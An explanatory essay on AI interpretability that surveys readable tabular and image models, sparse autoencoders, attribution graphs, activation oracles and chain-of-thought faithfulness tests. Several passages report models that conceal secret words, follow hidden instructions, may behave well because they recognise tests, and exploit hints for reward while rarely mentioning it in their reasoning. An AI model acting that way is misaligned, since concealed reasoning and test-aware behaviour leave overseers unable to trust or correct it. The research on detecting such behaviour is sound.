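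The models of late 2026 are further ahead. On TabArena's 51 datasets, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports an Elo rating of 1866 for TabPFN-3.5, against 1631 for its predecessor, TabPFN-3. *TabAbax* (2026) ranks 99 methods on the same datasets and puts Kumo-Tabular first at 1957, with TabPFN-3.5 at 1859 and the older TabPFN-2.6 at 1577. Elo ratings are only comparable within one table, but another table in *TabAbax* puts TabPFN-2.6 level with tuned CatBoost. If EBMs still trail CatBoost as they did in 2025, they are now far behind the leading models.

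Average results over many datasets can mislead someone who has only one dataset. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored slightly higher than XGBoost on heart disease (0.901 against 0.885) and diabetes (0.842 against 0.828). It scored lower than XGBoost on two sets of intensive-care records, MIMIC (0.792 against 0.819) and eICU (0.759 against 0.792).

Rudin's defenders can also object that benchmarks use fixed datasets, whereas much of the benefit of a readable model comes from finding and repairing faults in the data. The weights of a simple model, for example, revealed the reversed chest-pain codes. This is a fair objection, but it doesn't show that readable models are better overall, because post-hoc explanations can also help people find and repair faults, such as the header words that LIME exposed in the religion messages.

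Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the last layer of a tabular foundation model so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of training cases. The modified model performed on par with existing foundation models on 55 datasets. A doctor could see how much each earlier patient counted towards a prediction, but not why the network treated those patients as similar to hers, because the layers that compare them are as opaque as before.

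For tabular data, then, the accuracy premise holds for many datasets but not in general. This favours the milder of Rudin's two proposals. The accuracy lost by using a readable model varies so much between datasets that somebody has to measure it each time, and she would give that job to whoever wants to deploy the black box.

### Concept bottlenecks for images

Rules and curves don't suit photographs, because no one can read a rule about the brightness of pixel 4,017. A concept bottleneck model gets around this by working in two stages. It first predicts a list of named concepts from the image, such as "red breast" or "long bill", and then computes its answer from the concept scores alone, usually with a weighted sum:

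image → concept scores → answer

Users can correct a model that they can read directly. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe a skin lesion that their model misclassified as a basal cell carcinoma, largely because it had detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". When they set that concept's score to zero, the model's answer changed to the correct diagnosis. A dermatologist who saw no such nests in the image could do the same.

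*Concept frustration* (2026) notes that a concept bottleneck model may be less accurate than an unrestricted model when the task depends on concepts missing from its list. Designers have taken their lists from experts, databases and language models, and some of the choices were poor. For example, De Santis and colleagues found that a language model had suggested "warm to the touch" as a concept for photographs of skin.

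The opposite problem, leakage, makes a model look better than it is, because a concept score can carry information unrelated to the concept's name. Suppose a network's last layer holds two numbers, p and q, and the scores for "red breast" and "long bill" are p + q and p − q. Half the sum of the scores is p and half their difference is q, so the second stage can recover all the information in that layer, whatever the concepts are called. De Santis and colleagues explain that with enough concepts, even random words can match the accuracy of carefully chosen ones.

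Leakage can also happen when a model uses few concepts. One earlier method assigned each concept to a class and marked it as present only in images of that class. When De Santis and colleagues gave this method random words as concepts, it came close to the original network's accuracy on bird species while using only one or two words per prediction. A word marked as present only in images of one species is just another name for that species. Leakage also undermines corrections, because a user who changes a score to match what she sees may delete hidden information that the answer depended on.

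De Santis and colleagues at MIT and Politecnico di Milano take their concepts from a network already trained on the task. They apply a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the trained network's activations as combinations of a few directions. The language model GPT-4.1 proposes a name for each direction by comparing images that activate it strongly with images that don't. Because the name is only a guess, GPT-4.1 then marks the concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images. A new concept layer learns from those labels, and a weighted sum of its scores gives the answer.

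To limit leakage, they restrict the number of concepts that matter. They rank the concepts by the size of their contribution to a class's score and count how many it takes to reach 95% of the total. They then adjust the weighted sum until this count averages five, though individual predictions can use more.

| Images | Original network | With five concepts | Best earlier method with five |
|---|---|---|---|
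| 200 bird species | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Seven kinds of skin lesion | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 kinds of object | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

The new method clearly beats earlier ones, but it is still less accurate than the original networks on all three tasks. The loss is largest for skin lesions, the only medical task, where errors rise by about a third. Allowing more concepts narrows the gap but also brings back leakage, and at ten or more concepts per prediction the bird model did about as well with random words as with real concepts. The original networks are standard older designs, so a comparison with the best image models of 2026 would show a larger loss.

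People can also read only part of such a model, the weighted sum, because the stage that turns pixels into concept scores is still a neural network. De Santis and colleagues say that nobody has a systematic way to check whether that network learned the intended concepts or something that merely correlates with them. For the worst tenth of concepts on the skin images, an image with the concept scored higher than one without it only 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4.1, rather than dermatologists, provided the labels for that test.

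### Language models

Researchers at OpenAI have tried to make a model's whole calculation readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they set most of the weights to zero, keeping only the largest in each part of the network. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections for a person to trace.

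Researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could do the job with everything else held at its average value. These parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output, which determines which mark the model writes.

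Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict the model's mistakes, which is stronger evidence than a description alone. The circuit determines whether a list is nested inside another list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. They predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model miss the nesting. Long lists did cause this error, both in the model they studied and in ordinary models of similar ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained individually, unlike those of ordinary models.

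Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They doubt that such models will ever match frontier models. They studied only three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

Guide Labs, a company, has built a much larger model that is readable in a more limited sense. It announced the model in Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) as the first inherently interpretable language model, and published a technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, in June 2026. Steerling-8B has about eight billion parameters and learned from 1.35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Just before the output, it splits its internal state into parts, so that the score of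 every possible next token is an exact sum:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The library has 33,732 named concepts, and the model learns about three times as many unnamed ones on its own. For each token, it uses up to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts, far more than the five in the image models. The company reports that concepts account for 87.6% of the score on average, but this figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so readers can't tell how much of an answer comes from the named ones.

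Guide Labs had eight annotators rate how well its concept labels fitted lists of associated words. The labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for labels written by humans. The test covered only 34 concepts, and it assessed the names in the library, not how the model uses them. The company acknowledges that a concept named "sports" could also carry hidden information about gender, which would be another example of leakage.

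Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for LLaMA2 7B, 60.0% for LLaMA3 8B and 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. Guide Labs stresses that the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation, and claims that its concept layer reduces performance only by a small amount that doesn't grow with scale. It bases this claim on smaller models trained with and without the layer, the largest of which used less than 1/200 of Steerling's computation. The benchmark scores can't confirm or refute the claim, because the other models also differ from Steerling in their data and design.

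For language, the premise that readable models can be as accurate as opaque ones fails badly for models whose whole calculation can be traced, and it hasn't been tested at full scale for models where only the last step can be read. Guide Labs says it doesn't offer complete transparency. The sum at the end of Steerling-8B is exact, but an ordinary transformer still determines which concepts go into it.

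## The case for explaining a network by its internal features

Guide Labs and OpenAI got readable models by changing how they trained them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead want to explain networks as they are, including the most capable ones. At every layer, a network turns its input into a long list of numbers called activations. These researchers think they can split the activations into parts that each stand for something a person understands, and then explain an output by tracing how the parts combine. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as understanding the mechanisms behind networks' abilities in order to reach concrete scientific and engineering goals.

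If explaining a network by its internal features worked, it would show how the network uses its input, which Rudin found that heat maps do not show. Like other post-hoc methods, it would not make the network less accurate.

### Superposition

Neurons, the units that produce the individual numbers, are the natural parts to try first, but a single neuron often responds to things with no obvious connection. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a well-known neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

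The usual explanation is superposition. A network may have far more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction, which is a pattern across many neurons, and the patterns overlap. Two neurons can hold three concepts in this way:

Texas = (1, 0), music = (−0.5, 0.87), rain = (−0.5, −0.87)

A text about Texas produces the activation (1, 0). The test for a concept multiplies the activation by the concept's direction, number by number, and adds the results. Texas scores 1 while music and rain score −0.5, so only Texas is above zero. A text about music in Texas produces the sum of two directions, (0.5, 0.87), and only Texas and music score above zero. But all three directions add up to (0, 0), so a text about all three produces the same activation as a text about none. Superposition therefore works only when few concepts are present at once, which is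 a reasonable assumption for language because most texts mention few of the possible concepts.

Neither neuron in this example means much on its own. The first is positive for Texas and negative for both music and rain. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, where one neuron has several meanings, because polysemanticity can occur even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. For example, two concepts with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) would each use both neurons, although one neuron each would be enough.

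### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody knows a real network's directions in advance, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find them. An SAE has a dictionary of directions dᵢ, usually many more than the network has neurons, and each entry is a latent. For an activation x, the SAE first computes how active each latent is:

zᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

It then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions:

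x̂ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts w, c, d and b, using activations from a large body of text, to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total activity of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero. Nobody specifies what any latent should represent.

The text about music in Texas shows why the penalty is needed. The three directions add up to zero, so an SAE could rebuild (0.5, 0.87) with latents of 1 for Texas, 1 for music and 0 for rain, or with 2, 2 and 1. Both give zero error, but the penalty is 2λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours the one that leaves rain out.

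The penalty also favors latents that are smaller than their correct values. With λ = 0.1, latents of 0.9 and 0.9 have a total loss of 0.19, which is lower than the 0.20 for the correct values of 1 and 1. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues address this by choosing which latents are active separately from estimating how active they are, and applying the penalty only to the choice.

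A low loss doesn't prove that the latents are the network's own concepts. The researcher chooses the dictionary's size, and a single concept may split into several latents in a larger dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a synthetic test in which the true directions were known, and SAEs recovered only 9% of them.

### Labelling the latents

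A dictionary can have millions of latents, too many for people to label, so researchers have a language model label them. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the procedure in 2023 for neurons. One model reads passages in which the neuron is strongly active and proposes a label. A second model uses only the label to estimate how active the neuron is on each word of some new passages. The label's score is the correlation between these estimates and the real activations. In a simpler version, the second model picks out the passages that activate the latent, and the score is its accuracy. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, includes a score for automatic labels.

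This is a simulatability test applied to one latent at a time, and the result depends on which passages are used. Researchers at Anthropic found a latent in one of their models that is active on text about law and government in Texas. The label "Texas" would do well if the other test passages were all about cookery or football, but badly if some were about Texan cookery. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the general point that a label that performs well may fail on different data. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a latent labelled "God" that might also respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

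Even an accurate label is only half of an explanation, because it describes which inputs activate a latent but not how the latent affects the output.

### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs are meant to show how a model's internal features interact to produce its output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Their first example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first works out that the state is Texas or has simply memorised the sentence.

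Lindsey and colleagues first built a replacement for the layers of the model that, unlike attention, process the information at each word separately. They trained a relative of the SAE, with 30 million latents, to reproduce the output of those layers. For each prompt, they copied the attention patterns from the original model and added an error term for whatever the latents failed to reproduce. With the attention patterns and errors fixed, the input to each latent is a sum of contributions from earlier latents, and each arrow in the graph stands for one contribution. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes the method.

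The full graph is too large to read, so the researchers removed the parts with little effect on the output and grouped latents with related meanings by hand. The simplified graph has two main branches that lead to "Austin". In one, latents for "Dallas" activate latents for "Texas". In the other, latents for "capital" activate latents that promote naming a capital. "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", so the model combines two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

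Lindsey and colleagues tested this account of the replacement model by changing activations in the original model and observing its output. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group that promotes naming a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals. They then suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" latents, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

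The Sacramento result is good evidence that the "Texas" latents do what their label suggests, because a wrong label would have been unlikely to predict it. Lindsey and colleagues also fixed the groups and labels before the experiment. Some of their other checks are weaker evidence, because the method holds the earlier layers at chosen values during an intervention, which makes certain effects inside the network agree with the graph automatically. The researchers therefore put the most weight on changes in the final output.

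The researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but this was a judgement rather than a measurement. The cases they published are the successes, and even in those they believed they had found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. A trained reader could usually work out the overall picture from a graph in one or two hours, not counting the experiments needed to confirm it. The researchers warned that anyone using the method to look for dangerous reasoning would very likely miss some of it.

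### Translating activations into sentences

SAEs and attribution graphs take skill to read. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which introduced a newer method, conceded that these tools "don't speak for themselves". Several groups have therefore trained language models to describe activations in words.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models that take another model's activations as part of their prompt and answer questions about them. The prompt contains a placeholder for each activation v. After the second layer, the software adds v to the oracle's own activation h at that position, scaled to the same length:

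h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The oracle learned from about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the other model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the activations.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on models whose secrets never appear in the text. In one task, 20 models had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. In another task, a model followed hidden instructions written in code, and the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Across four tasks, the oracle matched or beat every earlier method that looks inside the model, but on one of them a method that used only the model's text did better. The oracle still failed to name the secret word about four times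 in five, which is a poor rate for an auditor, who wouldn't know which answers to believe.

An oracle's wrong answers come with no warning. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested five ways to estimate how reliable an answer is. For free-text answers, the best method was to sample twenty answers and measure how often they agreed. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes how training on a model with a secret word made oracles unable to report that word, although a simple classifier could still find it in the oracles' own activations.

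A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to explain. One copy turns an activation h into a short text z, and the other, which sees only that text, tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both for making the error small:

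‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

An NLA resembles an SAE that uses English text instead of a dictionary of features. The formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The copies are therefore first trained on summaries written by another language model, and a penalty keeps their text close to that style. The trained NLAs recover 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

To measure accuracy, researchers give the explanation alone to another language model and ask it about the original text. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) did this for the four NLAs that Anthropic has released. They then gave a judge model both the explanation and the text, and counted the explanation's claims that the text contradicted or didn't support.

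| Model explained | Correct answers about the text | Correct continuation chosen from ten | Claims contradicted or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

An explanation can be informative even when most of its claims are false, because the false claims tend to be close to the truth. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. That title still conveys the topic, both to a reader and to the copy that has to rebuild the activation. The last column probably overstates the problem, though, because the judge compared claims with the text alone. A correct statement about something the model was about to write would also count as unsupported.

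Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three models, invented content and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved. They limited the increase by changing the reward. Anthropic's researchers advise users to trust the themes of an explanation more than its details, and to trust a claim more if it recurs at several neighbouring words.

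The researchers also tested whether explanations describe something that affects the output. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 completes the couplet with "rabbit", and the NLA's text at the end of the first line already mentions rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in that text, turned the original and edited texts back into activations, and added the difference to the model. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This result is weaker than the Sacramento one, but it shows that the explanation captured something the model used.

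Much of the accuracy in the table could come from an NLA or an oracle reconstructing the nearby words from the activation and then commenting on those, as any reader of the text could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes this problem, called text inversion, as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that explanations from a closely related method identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple classifiers were better at detecting what the activations contained. Explanations can pass the identification test by summarizing the conversation, because a summary is enough to distinguish it from 999 others.

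Secret words are a better test because an explanation can't copy them from the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs to twelve models that had learned to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The NLAs named the word at 14–27% of positions, though some of these answers could still be guesses based on the models' hints.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

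Studies in 2025 tested whether SAEs do any practical job better than tools that need less compute. *SAEBench* mostly compares SAEs with one another. Besides labelling, it tests whether researchers can use the latents to remove specific knowledge from a model, correct a classifier that relies on a misleading cue, or change one fact about something without changing others. SAEs that did better on the standard measures of sparsity and reconstruction were not reliably better at these jobs.

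*AxBench* (2025) compares SAEs with simple methods on two tasks. The first is steering, which means making a model bring a given concept into its answers. A language model rates the answers for the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The simplest baseline, asking for the concept in the prompt, did best, and SAEs were far behind. The second task is detecting whether a text contains a concept. Here too, a simple baseline did better than SAEs. It averages the activations for texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the difference as the concept's direction.

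Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. The SAEs did worse than a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations fitted to labelled examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports similar results across many datasets. SAEs occasionally did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simple classifiers did not consistently improve results.

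Karvonen, Ong and colleagues included the newer methods in a comparison from August 2026, *Would this change your answer?* They collected odd behaviour from ordinary use of language models and looked for its causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short random-number program in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the parameters "max" and "min" were renamed "a" and "b".

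They then tested simulatability by having an AI agent read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimate how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some agents could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. None of the three tools improved predictions for either model tested, and the result was the same with predictors from three companies. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. NLA texts stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

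### Replies and changed aims

Defenders of SAEs can reply that these comparisons leave out the main purpose of SAEs, which is to find concepts that researchers didn't know to look for. A researcher has to choose a concept before training a probe, writing a steering prompt or subtracting two averages, whereas an SAE produces its dictionary without anyone specifying the concepts. Lindsey and colleagues accept that simple probes may be enough to test an idea about a model, but expect that coming up with the right idea will often be harder. The 2026 prediction test doesn't test whether SAEs help with this either, because the agents received the idea along with the question. Studies of audits can test whether the tools help people discover faults, and in one of them NLAs helped and SAEs didn't.

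Others dispute the results themselves. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) revisits the AxBench ratings with material from Stack Exchange forums and finds that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering. Its tests use two layers of one model, Gemma-2-9b-it, so they don't show that SAEs usually do better. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* takes a middle position. It advises researchers with a promising idea for better SAEs to pursue it, without pretending that the present ones are great.

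In late 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team gave up the ambition of reverse-engineering whole networks, a change Neel Nanda explained in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now chooses a safety problem that it can study on today's models, sets a measurable task, and uses whatever method works. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* takes its main example from Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, possibly because it recognised them as tests. Lindsey's team altered the activations associated with that recognition to see whether the good behaviour would last, which didn't require a full account of the network.

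Anthropic still uses the older tools, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls SAEs valuable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use NLAs mainly to suggest hypotheses, which they then check with attribution graphs, altered prompts or the training data. They acknowledge that an NLA is itself a black box, and that it can show what an activation contains but not the algorithm that produced it.

Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire thinks the original ambition is within reach because researchers were wrong about superposition. The blogger thezvi quotes him at length in *I Can See Everything*. Cammarata re-examined the famous cat-and-car neuron and concluded that it detects a V shape. In preliminary work on the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main function, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. If he is right,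 people could read many neurons directly, without an SAE. thezvi considers the work important but partly overstated, and warns against comparing the 90% with an earlier figure of 1.7%, because the two measure different things. Finding a neuron's main function also doesn't explain how it combines with all the others to produce an answer.

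## The case for asking the model to explain itself

A user can ask a language model in ordinary words why it gave an answer, and ask again if the reply is unclear. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* lists this as one advantage of self-explanations. Self-explanations also require no extra network and no access to the model's internals, unlike tools that translate activations into text.

Some researchers go further and think a model's account of itself may draw on information about its own computation that nobody could get by watching its inputs and outputs. If models have this privileged access, their explanations could be more faithful than any outsider's.

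One worry is that a language model can produce a plausible reason for anything. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that training text includes many examples of introspection, so a model can imitate it without any access to its own states.

### Before the answer or after it

A model writes a chain of thought before its answer. Each word it writes becomes part of its input for the next word, so the reasoning can affect the answer. An explanation written after the answer cannot have affected it, and can only be an accurate or inaccurate report of how the model reached it.

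But a chain of thought can also be unfaithful. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes to an answer:

prompt → chain of thought → answer

prompt → answer

Suppose a model writes out correct steps for 17 × 6 and then answers 102. It might have given the same answer without the steps. To find out, researchers have to change the steps and see whether the answer changes too. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes earlier work in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The effect on the answers varied considerably from task to task.

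### Planted hints

The most common test of a chain of thought uses a planted hint. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a remark such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is wrong. If the model switches to B, the hint is the likely cause, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. The score is

answers that switched to the hinted option, with the hint mentioned ÷ all answers that switched to the hinted option

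Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. By Young's account, they showed that suggested answers and other biasing features systematically shifted models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint on reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the model's answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning only 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, this appeared in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

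Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ran from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size said little about its score. The kind of hint mattered a great deal, and so did the method of scoring:

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and a panel of three models |
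|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap in the second row probably arises because a chain of thought can mention the professor and then argue for B on other grounds. A keyword search counts that as an acknowledgement, but Young asked Claude to check whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

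DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice its 2025 result, but the increase is poor evidence of progress. Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement than the 2025 study did, and the model may have changed between the two studies.

Someone who reads only the final answer learns much less. In a rougher count based on keywords alone, about 87.5% of chains of thought referred to the hint, compared with 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

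These scores have two weaknesses. First, some answers may switch to the hinted option by chance, especially when there are only four options. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint. Second, the scores leave out cases where the hint made no difference, so a model whose explanations always attributed its answer to the hint would get 100%. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) avoids this by measuring both how often explanations attribute the answer to a hint that mattered and how often they avoid doing so when the hint made no difference. Its score is the square root of the product of these two rates, which would give the same model zero.

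### When models stop taking hints

A hint test also works only on a model that follows hints. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that better models will follow hints less often and make fewer reasoning errors, so tests that rely on these failures will become less informative. If hints change 300 of 1,000 answers, researchers can estimate how often the model mentions the hints to within about six percentage points, but if hints change only 10, the margin is about 30 points. Those few cases may also be unusual. Anthropic acknowledged in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable test dedicated to faithful reasoning.

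The signal was still present in early 2026, at least for open-weight models. In Young's study, hints changed 20% to 45% of answers, depending on the model. But these hints were unusually blunt, and the study left out the leading proprietary models, where the problem should be worst.

### Predicting answers to similar questions

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Harry Mayne and colleagues proposed testing faithfulness by simulatability instead, which doesn't depend on the model making a mistake.

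The study covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The questions came from seven tabular datasets on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, income, employees leaving their jobs, bank marketing, and moral dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit.

Suppose a language model classifies a patient as having heart disease and gives his age as the decisive factor. Mayne and colleagues look in the same dataset for a patient who differs in at most two features, perhaps one from a younger age group. Another language model, the predictor, is given both patients' records and the first model's answer for the first patient. It then predicts the first model's answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. Using real records avoids the medically inconsistent patients that artificial edits can create. The study used 1,000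 pairs from each of seven datasets and averaged the results of five predictor models.

Their measure is the normalized simulatability gain:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 0.30. The explanations have removed 30% of the predictors' errors.

All 18 models had a positive gain, from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a gain of 34.7%. Larger Qwen models had larger gains than smaller ones, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, at 28.4% each, gained less than Gemma 3 4B. Giving models more time to reason made hardly any difference. For the Qwen models, explanations written for the user were more helpful than chains of thought, which were over five times as long.

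The gain also depended on the subject. It averaged 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations led predictors to make more errors. Gemma 3 12B's gain there was −30.4%.

In one dilemma, going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. The principle can't account for both choices, and the explanation gave no hint that gender mattered. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. Each model answered each question only once, though, so chance could account for any single reversal.

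Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. This happened in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The label is a little harsh, because the predictors would have been wrong about some of these cases even without the explanation.

The new measure is sensitive to noise when the predictor is already accurate. If accuracy is 98% without explanations, a rise of half a percentage point counts as a 25% gain, and chance alone could produce a rise that small. The study's predictors were far less accurate than that, but explanations helped the better ones less. Explanations raised accuracy by 11.9 points for Qwen3-32B, the weakest predictor, and by 4.8 for Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest. One reason is that weak models predicted too often that the answer would change. When the answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B predicted a change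 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% with it.

### Explanations from other models

An explanation might correct that bias without containing anything special about the model that wrote it. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. These are the normalized gains for the three best models in each family:

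| Family | With the model's own explanations | With other families' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations did better than explanations by other models in every model family, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. Some of the advantage could come from a model rereading its own chain of thought, but the Gemma models, which don't write one, still had an advantage of 1.7 points.

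The table also supports the less favorable interpretation that most of the predictive value comes from reasons any competent model would give for the same answer. Explanations written by other models achieved roughly 90% of the gain, even though those models had no access to the calculation they were explaining.

Explanations from an outside model may even be preferable when the purpose is to improve a model's answers. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, tested whether adding explanations to the worked examples in a prompt made a model more accurate. On classification tasks, explanations by an outside model typically helped most. We can learn little about self-knowledge from this result, because the researchers had each model explain the correct answer to questions it had got wrong.

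### Omitted causes and predictive information

The hint experiments suggest that models often leave out what caused their answers, but their explanations can still be informative, as the prediction experiments suggest. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease mainly because of a patient's age and chest pain, but also because the user wrote "I'm sure he has it". An explanation that cites only age and chest pain fails the hint test. It still helps an observer predict the model's answers for other patients, so it does well on simulatability gain. A gain of 30% also leaves 70% of the errors in place, so it is compatible with many omissions.

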